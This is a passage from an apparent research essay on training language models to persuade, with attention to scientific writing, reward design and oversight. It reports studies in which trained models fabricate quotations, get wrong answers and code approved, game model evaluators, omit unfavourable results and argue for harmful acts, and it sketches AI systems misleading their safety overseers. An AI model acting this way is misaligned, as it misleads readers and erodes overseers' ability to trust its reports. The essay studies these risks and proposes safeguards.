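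Hackenburg and colleagues also used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims. Its accuracy ratings for a subset of the claims correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The table shows how three changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
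| Model imitates successful conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o replaces August 2024 GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The first two rows are the most relevant to training. Choosing replies by predicted belief change made the models more persuasive and slightly less accurate, while imitating successful conversations made them more accurate but hardly more persuasive. The 2.22-point drop in accuracy is small next to the increase in Wei and colleagues' courtroom, but choosing the best of 12 replies also applies much less pressure than a hundred training steps. The third row compares two commercial models that differ in undisclosed ways, so it can't show what caused either change.

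Persuasive models mostly gave people more information. The most effective of eight prompts was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which made the model 27% more persuasive than simply asking it to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less effective. Across the prompts, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. Extra claims can't fully explain the reward model's success, because its choices added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' output. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained.

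Accuracy fell as the amount of information rose. Under the information prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training method would produce 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. The combination would therefore raise the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from roughly 0.9 to 6.6, and the number of accurate ones from 4.7 to 15.5.

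The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. AISI's own account of the research, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that a model pushed to supply facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, which changed its persuasive effect by −0.73 points (p = 0.157, implying a 95% confidence interval from about −1.7 to 0.3). But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the test provides little evidence about heavy fabrication. In Anthropic's 2024 study, by contrast, the prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments.

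If false claims persuade readers, training will reward them directly. If they are only a by-product of saying more, training will still increase them by rewarding that. The second case may be easier to fix, because a developer could limit the number of claims or require a source for each one without losing what makes the text persuasive.

Written text is less persuasive than conversation. A 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted people's opinions by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by about 3 points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

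In a smaller experiment, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, 2026) trained models to write persuasive texts and had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals largely removed, and first trained it on conspiracy websites so that it would comply with requests to persuade. Further training on arguments from Anthropic's study increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. A final stage, which used pairs of more and less persuasive arguments, added almost nothing (0.03).

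Here imitation training helped and preference training did not, which looks like the reverse of Hackenburg and colleagues' result. The quality of the preference data may explain the difference. Dalmiere and colleagues formed their pairs from individual ratings in Anthropic's data, so a large gap between two arguments' ratings will often reflect a difference between the two readers. Their imitation stage was also compared with an easier baseline, a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites instead of an ordinary chatbot.

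### Persuasion without being asked

Training a model to persuade on harmless topics could also make it persuade on others. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2026, first released in December 2025), Chang, Ho and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on the same Anthropic arguments. They first removed the 280 that used deception, and the rest were all about harmless subjects.

The researchers then gave the model statements on six kinds of topic, along with a simulated user who disagreed with each one. They instructed the model only to give an appropriate response. The table shows how often the model tried, in its first reply, to persuade the user that the statement was right.

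| Topic | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless facts | 91% | 93% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |
| Undermining control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

The change is clearest for conspiracy theories. The increase for plainly harmful acts is small. In one alarming example, though, a user said that kidnapping and torture were wrong, and the original model agreed, but the trained model replied that extreme measures might sometimes be necessary.

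The training format may explain part of the result. Each example paired a claim with an argument for it, so the model could have learned to argue for whatever statement it received, rather than a general tendency to persuade. This doesn't explain every case, since the trained model sometimes argued against the statement. Chang and colleagues used a single training run, and their comparison with the original model can't separate the effect of persuasive text from that of further training in general. They counted attempts to persuade but didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

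Given this result, a company that trains a model to write persuasive scientific abstracts could check whether the model has also become more one-sided when a researcher asks for a neutral summary of the evidence.

### Listeners made of software

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) gives a more encouraging account of what trained persuaders learn. It starts from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about influencing rational listeners by controlling what information they receive. This can work without lying. Suppose 30 of 100 new drugs work, and a doctor prescribes a drug only if it has at least a 50% chance of working. If she knows only that 30% work, she prescribes none, and if she knows which ones work, she prescribes those 30. But suppose the manufacturer designs a test that labels all 30 working drugs and 30 of the 70 useless ones "promising".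 Half the promising drugs work, so she prescribes all 60, even if she knows exactly how the test behaves.

Cheng and You trained Llama 3.2 3B to argue for claims taken from human debates, with Llama 3.1 8B as the listener. The reward was how far the listener's stance moved on a seven-point scale. In three-round conversations, GRPO training raised the average movement from 0.21 to 0.38 points. They report, with example transcripts, that the trained model learned to include more information and make more calibrated claims. But the reward didn't depend on whether the information was true, and the debates had no fixed list of evidence to check it against. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the added information was accurate.

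The gains also varied by listener. Training increased how far the model moved Mistral 7B, from 1.34 to 1.58 points, and Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.80 to 0.87, though neither had taken part in the training. The choice of listener mattered more than the training, since the untrained model moved Mistral six times as far as it moved Llama. With a single message, as in a paper, training added only 0.04 points for Llama, 0.06 for Qwen and 0.16 for Mistral.

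Models also may not change their minds for the same reasons as people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind with whether it had changed real people's minds, and found only slight agreement for every model tested. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to how closely an argument stuck to the topic, and less to novelty and emotion. A writing model trained to persuade such models might learn to cite authorities and stay on topic without necessarily becoming more persuasive to people.

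A listener can also be too easy to persuade. Bozdag and colleagues describe this problem in the title of their August 2026 paper, *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*. If a simulated reader will give up a correct belief under pressure, rewarding a model for shifting beliefs also rewards it for applying pressure. A similar concern applies to El and Zou's simulated customers and voters, and trained models can mislead human raters as well.

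One advantage of simulated listeners is that developers can check their beliefs as often as necessary. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) rewards the persuader after every turn. The researchers ask the listener three yes-or-no questions in a hidden copy of the conversation, including whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. Each answer is scored as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The persuader's reward for that turn is half the change in the average score, so a rise from −0.3 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.25.

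With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best model trained without the turn-by-turn reward. A developer could adapt the method to papers by questioning a simulated reviewer after each section to see which one changed its mind. But the three questions don't test whether the persuader's claims are true. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask the listener whether it felt pressured, although their method would allow this.

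### Courtrooms, conversations and papers

Scientific writing resembles the courtroom in that a paper draws on a fixed set of results, and readers usually see only what its authors chose to report. A developer with access to those results could count fabricated claims as Wei and colleagues did, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' method would require checking every claim against the outside world.

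A good reviewer reading about a failed trial closely resembles the stubborn juror. If a trial's result is strong, honest writing earns most of the available reward. When the main outcome shows no effect, a paper can honestly say little in the drug's favor, so a model rewarded for belief in the drug can gain more only by going beyond the evidence. We should therefore expect the worst distortion in papers with weak or null results.

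Most of the other differences make papers a less risky setting, at least with human readers. A paper is a single message, and in these experiments single messages were less persuasive than conversations. Specialists know more about their field than the British public knows about 707 political issues, and they can look up references or ask for data. Human authors also risk their reputation if colleagues find an invented result, whereas a model faces only the penalties in its reward. These protections are much weaker if an AI reviewer supplies the reward, since the reader is then a language model, as in the courtroom.

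Scientific writing is riskier than the courtroom in one respect, because its most common distortions don't require fabrication. In the back-pain example, if belief in drug X is measured from 0 to 1, a reward for raising it would be 0.1 for the spun abstract and −0.2 for the cautious one, a difference of 0.3. Wei and colleagues' penalty would exactly cancel that difference, but only if the auditor counted the missing main outcome as misrepresentation. An auditor that looked only for claims the results didn't support would find none and apply no penalty.

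## How serious the safety risk is

Training systems to write persuasive science could do harm in three ways. People could use them to make false claims look scientific. AI systems could become so much more persuasive than people that readers can't properly evaluate their arguments. If people approve AI-run research because it seems convincing, training could reward persuasive errors. The last danger seems the most serious, because it requires neither a dishonest user nor an exceptionally persuasive model.

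### False claims in scientific form

Someone who wants to sell a useless supplement or discredit a vaccine could ask an AI system for a paper with a plausible method, a sober tone and invented results. Readers might then trust the claim as they would real research. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a language model generated fraudulent medical articles.

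Kowal and colleagues tested whether models would try to argue for harmful or false claims when told to, whether or not they succeeded. They used 600 statements on the same six kinds of topic as Chang and colleagues, from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts. One model was told to argue for each statement, a second played a user who strongly doubted it, and a third judged whether the first had tried to persuade. Many leading models, open and closed, often tried to persuade even when the topic was incitement or radicalisation. Jailbreaks (prompts or modifications that get around a model's safeguards) could make them try more often.

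The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. But refusals would do little to protect science, because a harmful request can look ordinary. If a company asks for a more compelling abstract of its failed back-pain trial, it is requesting a routine edit, and a safeguard that screens for dangerous topics would have nothing to flag.

The best reply to the misuse argument is that fraudsters can already produce persuasive prose. People faked papers long before language models existed, and persuasive models are now widely available, including one in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments that is small enough to run on a laptop. Another persuasive writing system would therefore add little to what a determined fraudster can already do. A fake paper also has to get past reviewers and attract readers before it can do much harm.

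That reply is fairly convincing for a single fake paper. It is weaker for a system trained on reviewers' scores, which learns to get papers past the reviewers who would otherwise stop them. Such a system could also produce papers far faster than people can check them. The added risk from misuse therefore comes more from the ability to produce papers that reviewers are likely to accept, quickly and with little effort, than from better prose.

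### Whether AI persuades better than people

Until mid-2025, the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which would be half a point on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

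The results varied far more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the variation could be explained by the model, the topic and the format, meaning whether people read a single message or had a conversation. When they analyzed all three factors together, AI did much worse relative to people in single messages than in conversations. But that analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results, and format made no significant difference when they tested it alone. Five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old.

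Larger models did not seem likely to change the picture much. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 people. The journal *PNAS* published the study as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). Their estimates imply that a message from a model with N billion parameters shifts opinion by about

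effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N/37.9) percentage points

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds 1.26 × ln(10) = 2.9 points. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, but gaining another 2.9 requires 630 billion more parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the largest models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or less. Their own curve suggests a larger difference, since 2.9 points is half the average effect. However, in direct comparisons, Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

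Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that larger models were more persuasive mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. The largest models already did both perfectly, so making models larger still would help little. But nobody had trained these models to persuade, and the researchers warned that such training might make models more persuasive than this limit implied. Their 2025 study of conversations supports the warning. They predicted that 100 times as much computing power would add 3.2 points, slightly less than the gap between two versions of GPT-4o that they believed were the same size.

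*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) found that AI was clearly more persuasive than people. In three experiments, British adults discussed one of ten policy proposals by text with either a person or a leading AI model, without being told which. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI shifted it.

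| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which proposals to use, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In a fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

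### Length, speed and the scientific reader

The 2026 result conflicts with the meta-analysis less than it seems to. AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Seven of the 12 results in the meta-analysis came from single messages of under 500 words, so AI had little chance to gain an advantage by writing more.

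The quantity of information seems to have mattered most. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were also poor at noticing inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up.

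None of these studies tested scientific papers on expert readers. The meta-analysis covered politics, health, propaganda and a quiz, and all seven studies recruited people through online panels. Two studies of health messages came closest to science, but one of them, on vaccination, measured only how effective people thought the messages were, which is a poor guide to whether the messages change minds. The 2026 experiments used policy proposals and a charity appeal. In them, AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 among those who knew more. This hints that specialists would be harder to persuade, but the trend may not extend that far, because even the best-informed members of an online panel know much less than specialists.

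AI also loses much of its advantage in a scientific paper, because human authors have months to write, journals limit the length, and readers can go at their own pace. The advantage would return when authors exchange messages with reviewers, as they do at some conferences, or when a few referees must review many AI-written submissions.

Those who think the danger is exaggerated can also point out that the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers add that messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. Both points are more reassuring about public opinion than about peer review. A reviewer who believes a claim for only a month may accept the paper during that month, and the paper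 stays in the literature after the reviewer stops believing it.

### Rewarding convincing errors

A system that does research can win more approval by doing better work or by making bad work more convincing. Suppose a share s of its papers are sound, and reviewers approve a share a of the sound papers and a share f of the unsound ones. Then

approval rate = s × a + (1 − s) × f

If half the papers are sound, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones and 41% of the unsound ones, raising the share of sound papers by ten percentage points adds 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.41) = 4.9 points to the overall approval rate. Raising the approval rate for unsound papers from 41% to 51% adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.0 points without improving the science. The incentive shifts further towards convincing errors on harder problems, where fewer papers are sound. If only 20% are sound, the same improvement in the science still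 adds 4.9 points, but making errors more convincing adds 8.0.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually applied through a reward model. Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

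| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly improved. People spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so careless checking doesn't seem to explain this. In the earlier example, the first row's figures would raise the share of approved papers that are unsound from 31% to 42%.

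The trained models made their errors harder to spot. One model, asked about the economics of open-access publishing, chose the wrong answer and supported it with invented quotations full of statistics about the British and Australian economies. A person checking the answer wrote that the statistics showed it was correct. On programming problems, a trained model wrote tangled code that passed every test its human judges thought of. In one case, its program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the one it wrote before training. A research system could learn which checks referees make and satisfy only those.

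Later work casts serious doubt on these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the training setup. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 during training, so the model usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model never received the passages, so it could score arguments only on how right they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three experiments, using a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the tests with people. Wen replied that such cuts are common in practice and that human judges often lack time to check long documents too.

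Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. But they may be more relevant to research than to chatbots, because they show what can happen when a writer doesn't know the answer and a judge can't check it. Nobody yet knows the answer to an open research question, and reviewers rarely see the raw data behind a paper.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The spun back-pain abstract is a clear case of paltering.

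*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) replaced the human judge with a model that answered questions about each solution. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the trained model had learned to get wrong solutions approved. The collapse did not occur when the evaluator had the correct answers for 1% of the training problems. This is encouraging where some answers are known, but a research group working on open questions would have to take those answers from solved problems, which may differ from the open ones.

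### AI-run research on AI safety

Suppose a developer asks AI systems to test whether a new training method makes models more honest. The systems design and run the experiments, then write a persuasive report, which the developer's staff approve. If the method has only taught models to hide dishonesty from the tests, the report could lead the developer to use the method on its next model. That model might then help with the next round of safety research, and staff would have even less reason to suspect the earlier result.

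If staff approval feeds back into training, AI systems can learn to mislead their overseers without anyone intending it. They might leave out a failed experiment that would have raised doubts, just as a writing model can learn to omit a trial's main outcome. An AI system with harmful goals could also mislead its overseers deliberately, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention auditors of AI systems as possible targets of persuasion. The two cases may call for different detectors. Wen and colleagues tried a method that reads a model's internal activity. It had found deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the model they had trained.

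How much damage this could do depends on how easily people can check the work. Other researchers can run a proof through a proof checker or rerun a program on new cases. But safety researchers often have to judge whether a small experiment provides any evidence about a more capable future system. No quick test can settle that, so they are more likely to rely on how convincing the argument is. Replacing them with AI reviewers wouldn't solve this, because wording sways AI reviewers too.

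### When more persuasive models help the truth

The strongest evidence against the oversight argument comes from debates between models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked whether each quotation really appeared in it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they answered without the story or any help.

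When Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, which is the opposite of what the simple version of the oversight argument implies. Persuasive skill helped here because each debater faced an opponent who had read the same story and was trying to expose the debater's mistakes. Checking the quotations also made invented evidence nearly worthless. Under those conditions, the debater defending the correct answer has more evidence available, and a skilled debater uses it better.

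In the back-pain example, the spun abstract would do badly in such a debate. An opponent with the full results would quote the 2.1-point difference in pain and its p-value of 0.23, and the judge could see that both came from the trial. A more skilful opponent would expose the omission sooner.

Without an opponent, a more skilled persuader can make judges less accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) ran similar contests with human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser, who might be arguing for either answer. When they compared these results with those for less skilled AI debaters, greater skill went with more accurate judgements in debates but less accurate ones with a single adviser.

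Later studies mostly support debate over a single adviser but find smaller or more limited benefits. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat the single adviser on every task. It also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks. Stronger debaters made judges modestly more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found that training models to win debates against copies of themselves improved judges' accuracy, while training them to persuade a judge without an opponent did not.

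Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to science, in which models debated disputed claims about COVID-19 in front of human judges. The judges were about 10% more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single model. They were not experts, and the claims were short, with answers that were already known.

A paper by a single author, human or AI, resembles the single adviser more than the debate. Referees may object, but they usually have only a few hours and see only what the author submits. Readers can check that a quoted number matches the paper's results section, but they need the data to check the results section itself. An AI opponent would need access to the experiment's full records, including failed runs, to do what Khan and colleagues' debaters did.

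An author could partly make up for the missing opponent by presenting both sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged answers from an AI system that was wrong half the time. The study measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The 31% and 42% above are the same measure for papers. False trust was very high when explanations argued only for the answer, and lowest when they gave points for and against it. A limitations section could have the same effect in a paper if it includes the limitations that matter, but an author rewarded for approval has an incentive to list only the harmless ones.

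### How developers and regulators treat persuasion

Companies and regulators disagree on whether persuasion belongs among the most severe risks from AI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tracks and the safeguards each one requires. The first version, from December 2023, listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. The second version, from April 2025, dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

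Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could plausibly result. DeepMind treats harmful manipulation mainly as a misuse risk.

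The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also requires signatories to assess the most capable models for four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI signed it, so it has agreed to assess harmful manipulation, a risk it removed from its own framework three months earlier. Since February 2025, the AI Act itself has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm.

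All these rules focus on influence over large groups or high-stakes decisions, so a model that spins abstracts would probably fall well below their thresholds. A system that misleads the people overseeing its research could do more damage, but that risk fits better under other headings, such as loss of control in the EU code or AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement measure how much a system can speed up AI research, not how often people approve its research when that research is wrong.

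## Rewards that tie claims to evidence

A reward based on readers' approval or change in belief is the same whether or not they were right to be convinced. To reward clear, convincing writing without also rewarding overstatement, a developer has to make the reward depend on the evidence. The developer can compare the evidence with what the text claims or with what readers believe after reading it.

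### Scoring claims against the paper

Joseph James and colleagues built *RIGOURATE*, released in January 2026, to measure how far a paper's claims go beyond its results. They collected 872 machine-learning papers submitted to ICLR or NeurIPS, keeping only those whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. Eight language models picked out 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions and searched the rest of each paper for supporting text, tables and figures. The models then rated each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first using the paper alone and then using each peer review as well. For the test papers, the average of these ratings is the reference score.

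In a small case study, the researchers reworded one claim and kept the evidence the same. A version beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1, one that reported a "consistent inward movement" scored 0.6, and one beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85. The paper contained no formal proof, so the last version is false as well as exaggerated. The 0.1 version also claims less than the others, so a writing model rewarded for low scores could earn its reward by claiming very little.

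James and colleagues also trained smaller models to predict the reference scores. The best, with 8 billion parameters, was wrong by 0.153 on average, and its predictions correlated with the reference scores at 0.65, up from 0.43 before training. Both figures measure agreement with other language models. Only two people checked the automatic scores, on 30 claims, and agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If the score were used in training, phrases that the scorer wrongly treats as modest would become more common.

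Omission is a more serious problem. The annotating models were told to look for evidence that supports a claim, so a result that counts against it may never reach the scorer. In the spun back-pain abstract, the p-value of 0.03 directly supports "significantly improved sleep." The five secondary outcomes that showed no benefit don't support anything the abstract says, so the models could miss them. "Promising new option" might still get a high score, and the omission of the main outcome gets no score because it is not a claim.

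The scorer also takes a paper's results as given, so it would count claims based on invented results as supported. James and colleagues say a high score should lead to closer human review but not be grounds for rejecting a paper. They did not use the score as a training reward.

### Rewarding accurate belief

A developer can also reward a text for bringing readers' beliefs closer to what the evidence warrants. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 60% likely to be true, and a reader starts out thinking it 30% likely. If the reader's belief after reading is b, the squared error will be (1 − b)² if the claim is true and b² if it is false. The expected squared error is

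0.6 × (1 − b)² + 0.4 × b²

| Belief after reading | Belief shift | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (unchanged) | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

Moving the reader from 0.3 to 0.9 shifts their belief twice as far as moving them to 0.6, but leaves them no more accurate than before they read anything. The expected squared error simplifies to 0.24 + (b − 0.6)², where b is the reader's belief. The error is therefore smallest when belief matches the evidence, and overshooting adds as much error as falling short by the same amount. This squared-error score, called the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest probabilities do best on average.

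This reward also removes the need to decide which direction of belief shift counts as success. Suppose the back-pain trial justifies only a 0.05 probability that drug X noticeably relieves pain. Readers who start at 0.5 have an expected squared error of 0.25. The cautious abstract moves them to 0.3 and lowers the error to 0.11, while the spun abstract moves them to 0.6 and raises it to 0.35.

To set the reward, someone must know how much confidence the evidence warrants, and experts may disagree about whether that is 0.6 or 0.4. A scoring rule partly avoids this problem by basing the reward on whether the claim turns out to be true. If 60 of 100 similar claims turn out to be true, a writer who leaves readers with 0.6 confidence in each gets a better average score than one who leaves them at any other single value, even though nobody worked out the 0.6 in advance. But for research claims,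 the answer may come only from a larger trial or a replication years later, and many claims never get either.

### Training on questions with known answers

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a reward of this kind on trivia questions, whose answers are known. The model, Llama 2 7B, wrote a paragraph about a question's topic. A simulated reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer, minus penalties that kept the probabilities consistent and the writer close to its starting point. The logarithm is −0.11 for a probability of 0.9, −0.69 for 0.5 and −3.0 for 0.05, so the reward is much lower when a paragraph makes the reader confident of a wrong answer.

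Band and colleagues compared their new model, which wrote phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", with a model they had trained only to be factually correct. Readers' confidence better matched how often they were right when they read the new model's paragraphs, and they were right at least as often. This held for human readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on science exam and biomedical questions, which were not part of the training.

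The experiment also suggests that a writer could game the reward by making vague claims. When the models wrote biographies, a larger share of their claims were correct but imprecise. A paper writer could likewise report that drug X "may affect some aspects of health". Specific questions would discourage this, since a reader couldn't tell from that sentence how much pain had fallen.

Another experiment trained a model to leave its listener with true beliefs. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, simulated a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house. The researchers knew the house's features, such as whether it had a garage, and measured how much the conversation moved the buyer's beliefs toward or away from the facts.

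Training Llama 3.1 8B to keep this measure of false beliefs low brought it to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard chat version. Task success was also about a quarter lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice. Training the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations gave a milder trade-off, with 0.25 for false beliefs and 0.52 for task success.

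Testing what readers believe can catch omissions that a check of individual claims would miss. A buyer who is never told that a house has no garage will get a question about the garage wrong, and a reader of the spun abstract will get wrong whether drug X reduced pain more than the placebo did. The writer could learn which questions usually come up and neglect everything else, so a developer would have to vary the questions and, where the reader is simulated, check the results on people.

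### Correct answers with unsupported reasons

Rewarding correct conclusions does not ensure honest reasons for them. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources, summarise the evidence with citations and answer a question. They started from a model that had learned by imitating good examples, then compared two rewards. One depended only on whether the answer was correct, and the other also depended on whether the cited sources supported the summary.

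| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Correct answers rewarded | Support also rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Claims without cited support | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Factual support, 0 to 5 | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| Coverage of key evidence, 0 to 100 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |

Rewarding correct answers alone made the model more accurate but made its reasons worse. In one case, it recommended the right drugs but wrote that one of them had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38%. In the trial it named, the drug reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38% and major cardiovascular events by 14%. The model had largely stopped using its sources. When the researchers replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text, its accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 for the model that also had to support its claims.

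For the better reward, a separate language model estimates the probability that each claim in the summary follows from the sources it cites. If every probability is above 0.7, the support score is their average. Otherwise, the support score is −0.5 and a correct answer earns no credit. The total reward is the credit for the answer plus half the support score, along with two small terms that discourage irrelevant and excessive searching.

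| Output | Credit for answer | Support score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, claims average 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| Wrong, claims average 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Correct, one unsupported claim | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Without the gate, the output in the last row would earn 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, more than a wrong answer with good support. When Chen and colleagues removed only the gate, unsupported claims rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. The gate therefore limits unsupported claims more than a term that a high enough score elsewhere can outweigh. In Baidu's RELATE, for example, extra clicks could outweigh such a term.

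GPT-5.5 did the final scoring, so these results don't depend on the checker used in training. Two physicists who examined 300 claims also found a large gap between the two trained models. But the task was to answer questions with known answers, not to write papers.

### What a support check leaves out

The model could have gamed this reward by attaching many citations to each claim to raise the chance that one would fit, which is one reason for the penalty on long searches. When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight on support, the model began to hedge, and its accuracy fell from 75.1% to 74.1%.

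The researchers acknowledge that their checker may miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats, which are the main faults of the spun back-pain abstract. To address this, a developer could also reward a writer for including the claims that a good summary should contain. Physicians had listed these claims for each question, but the researchers used the lists only to measure coverage during testing. If a trial names its main outcome in advance, that outcome is the most important item on the list, and the developer doesn't need an expert to identify it.

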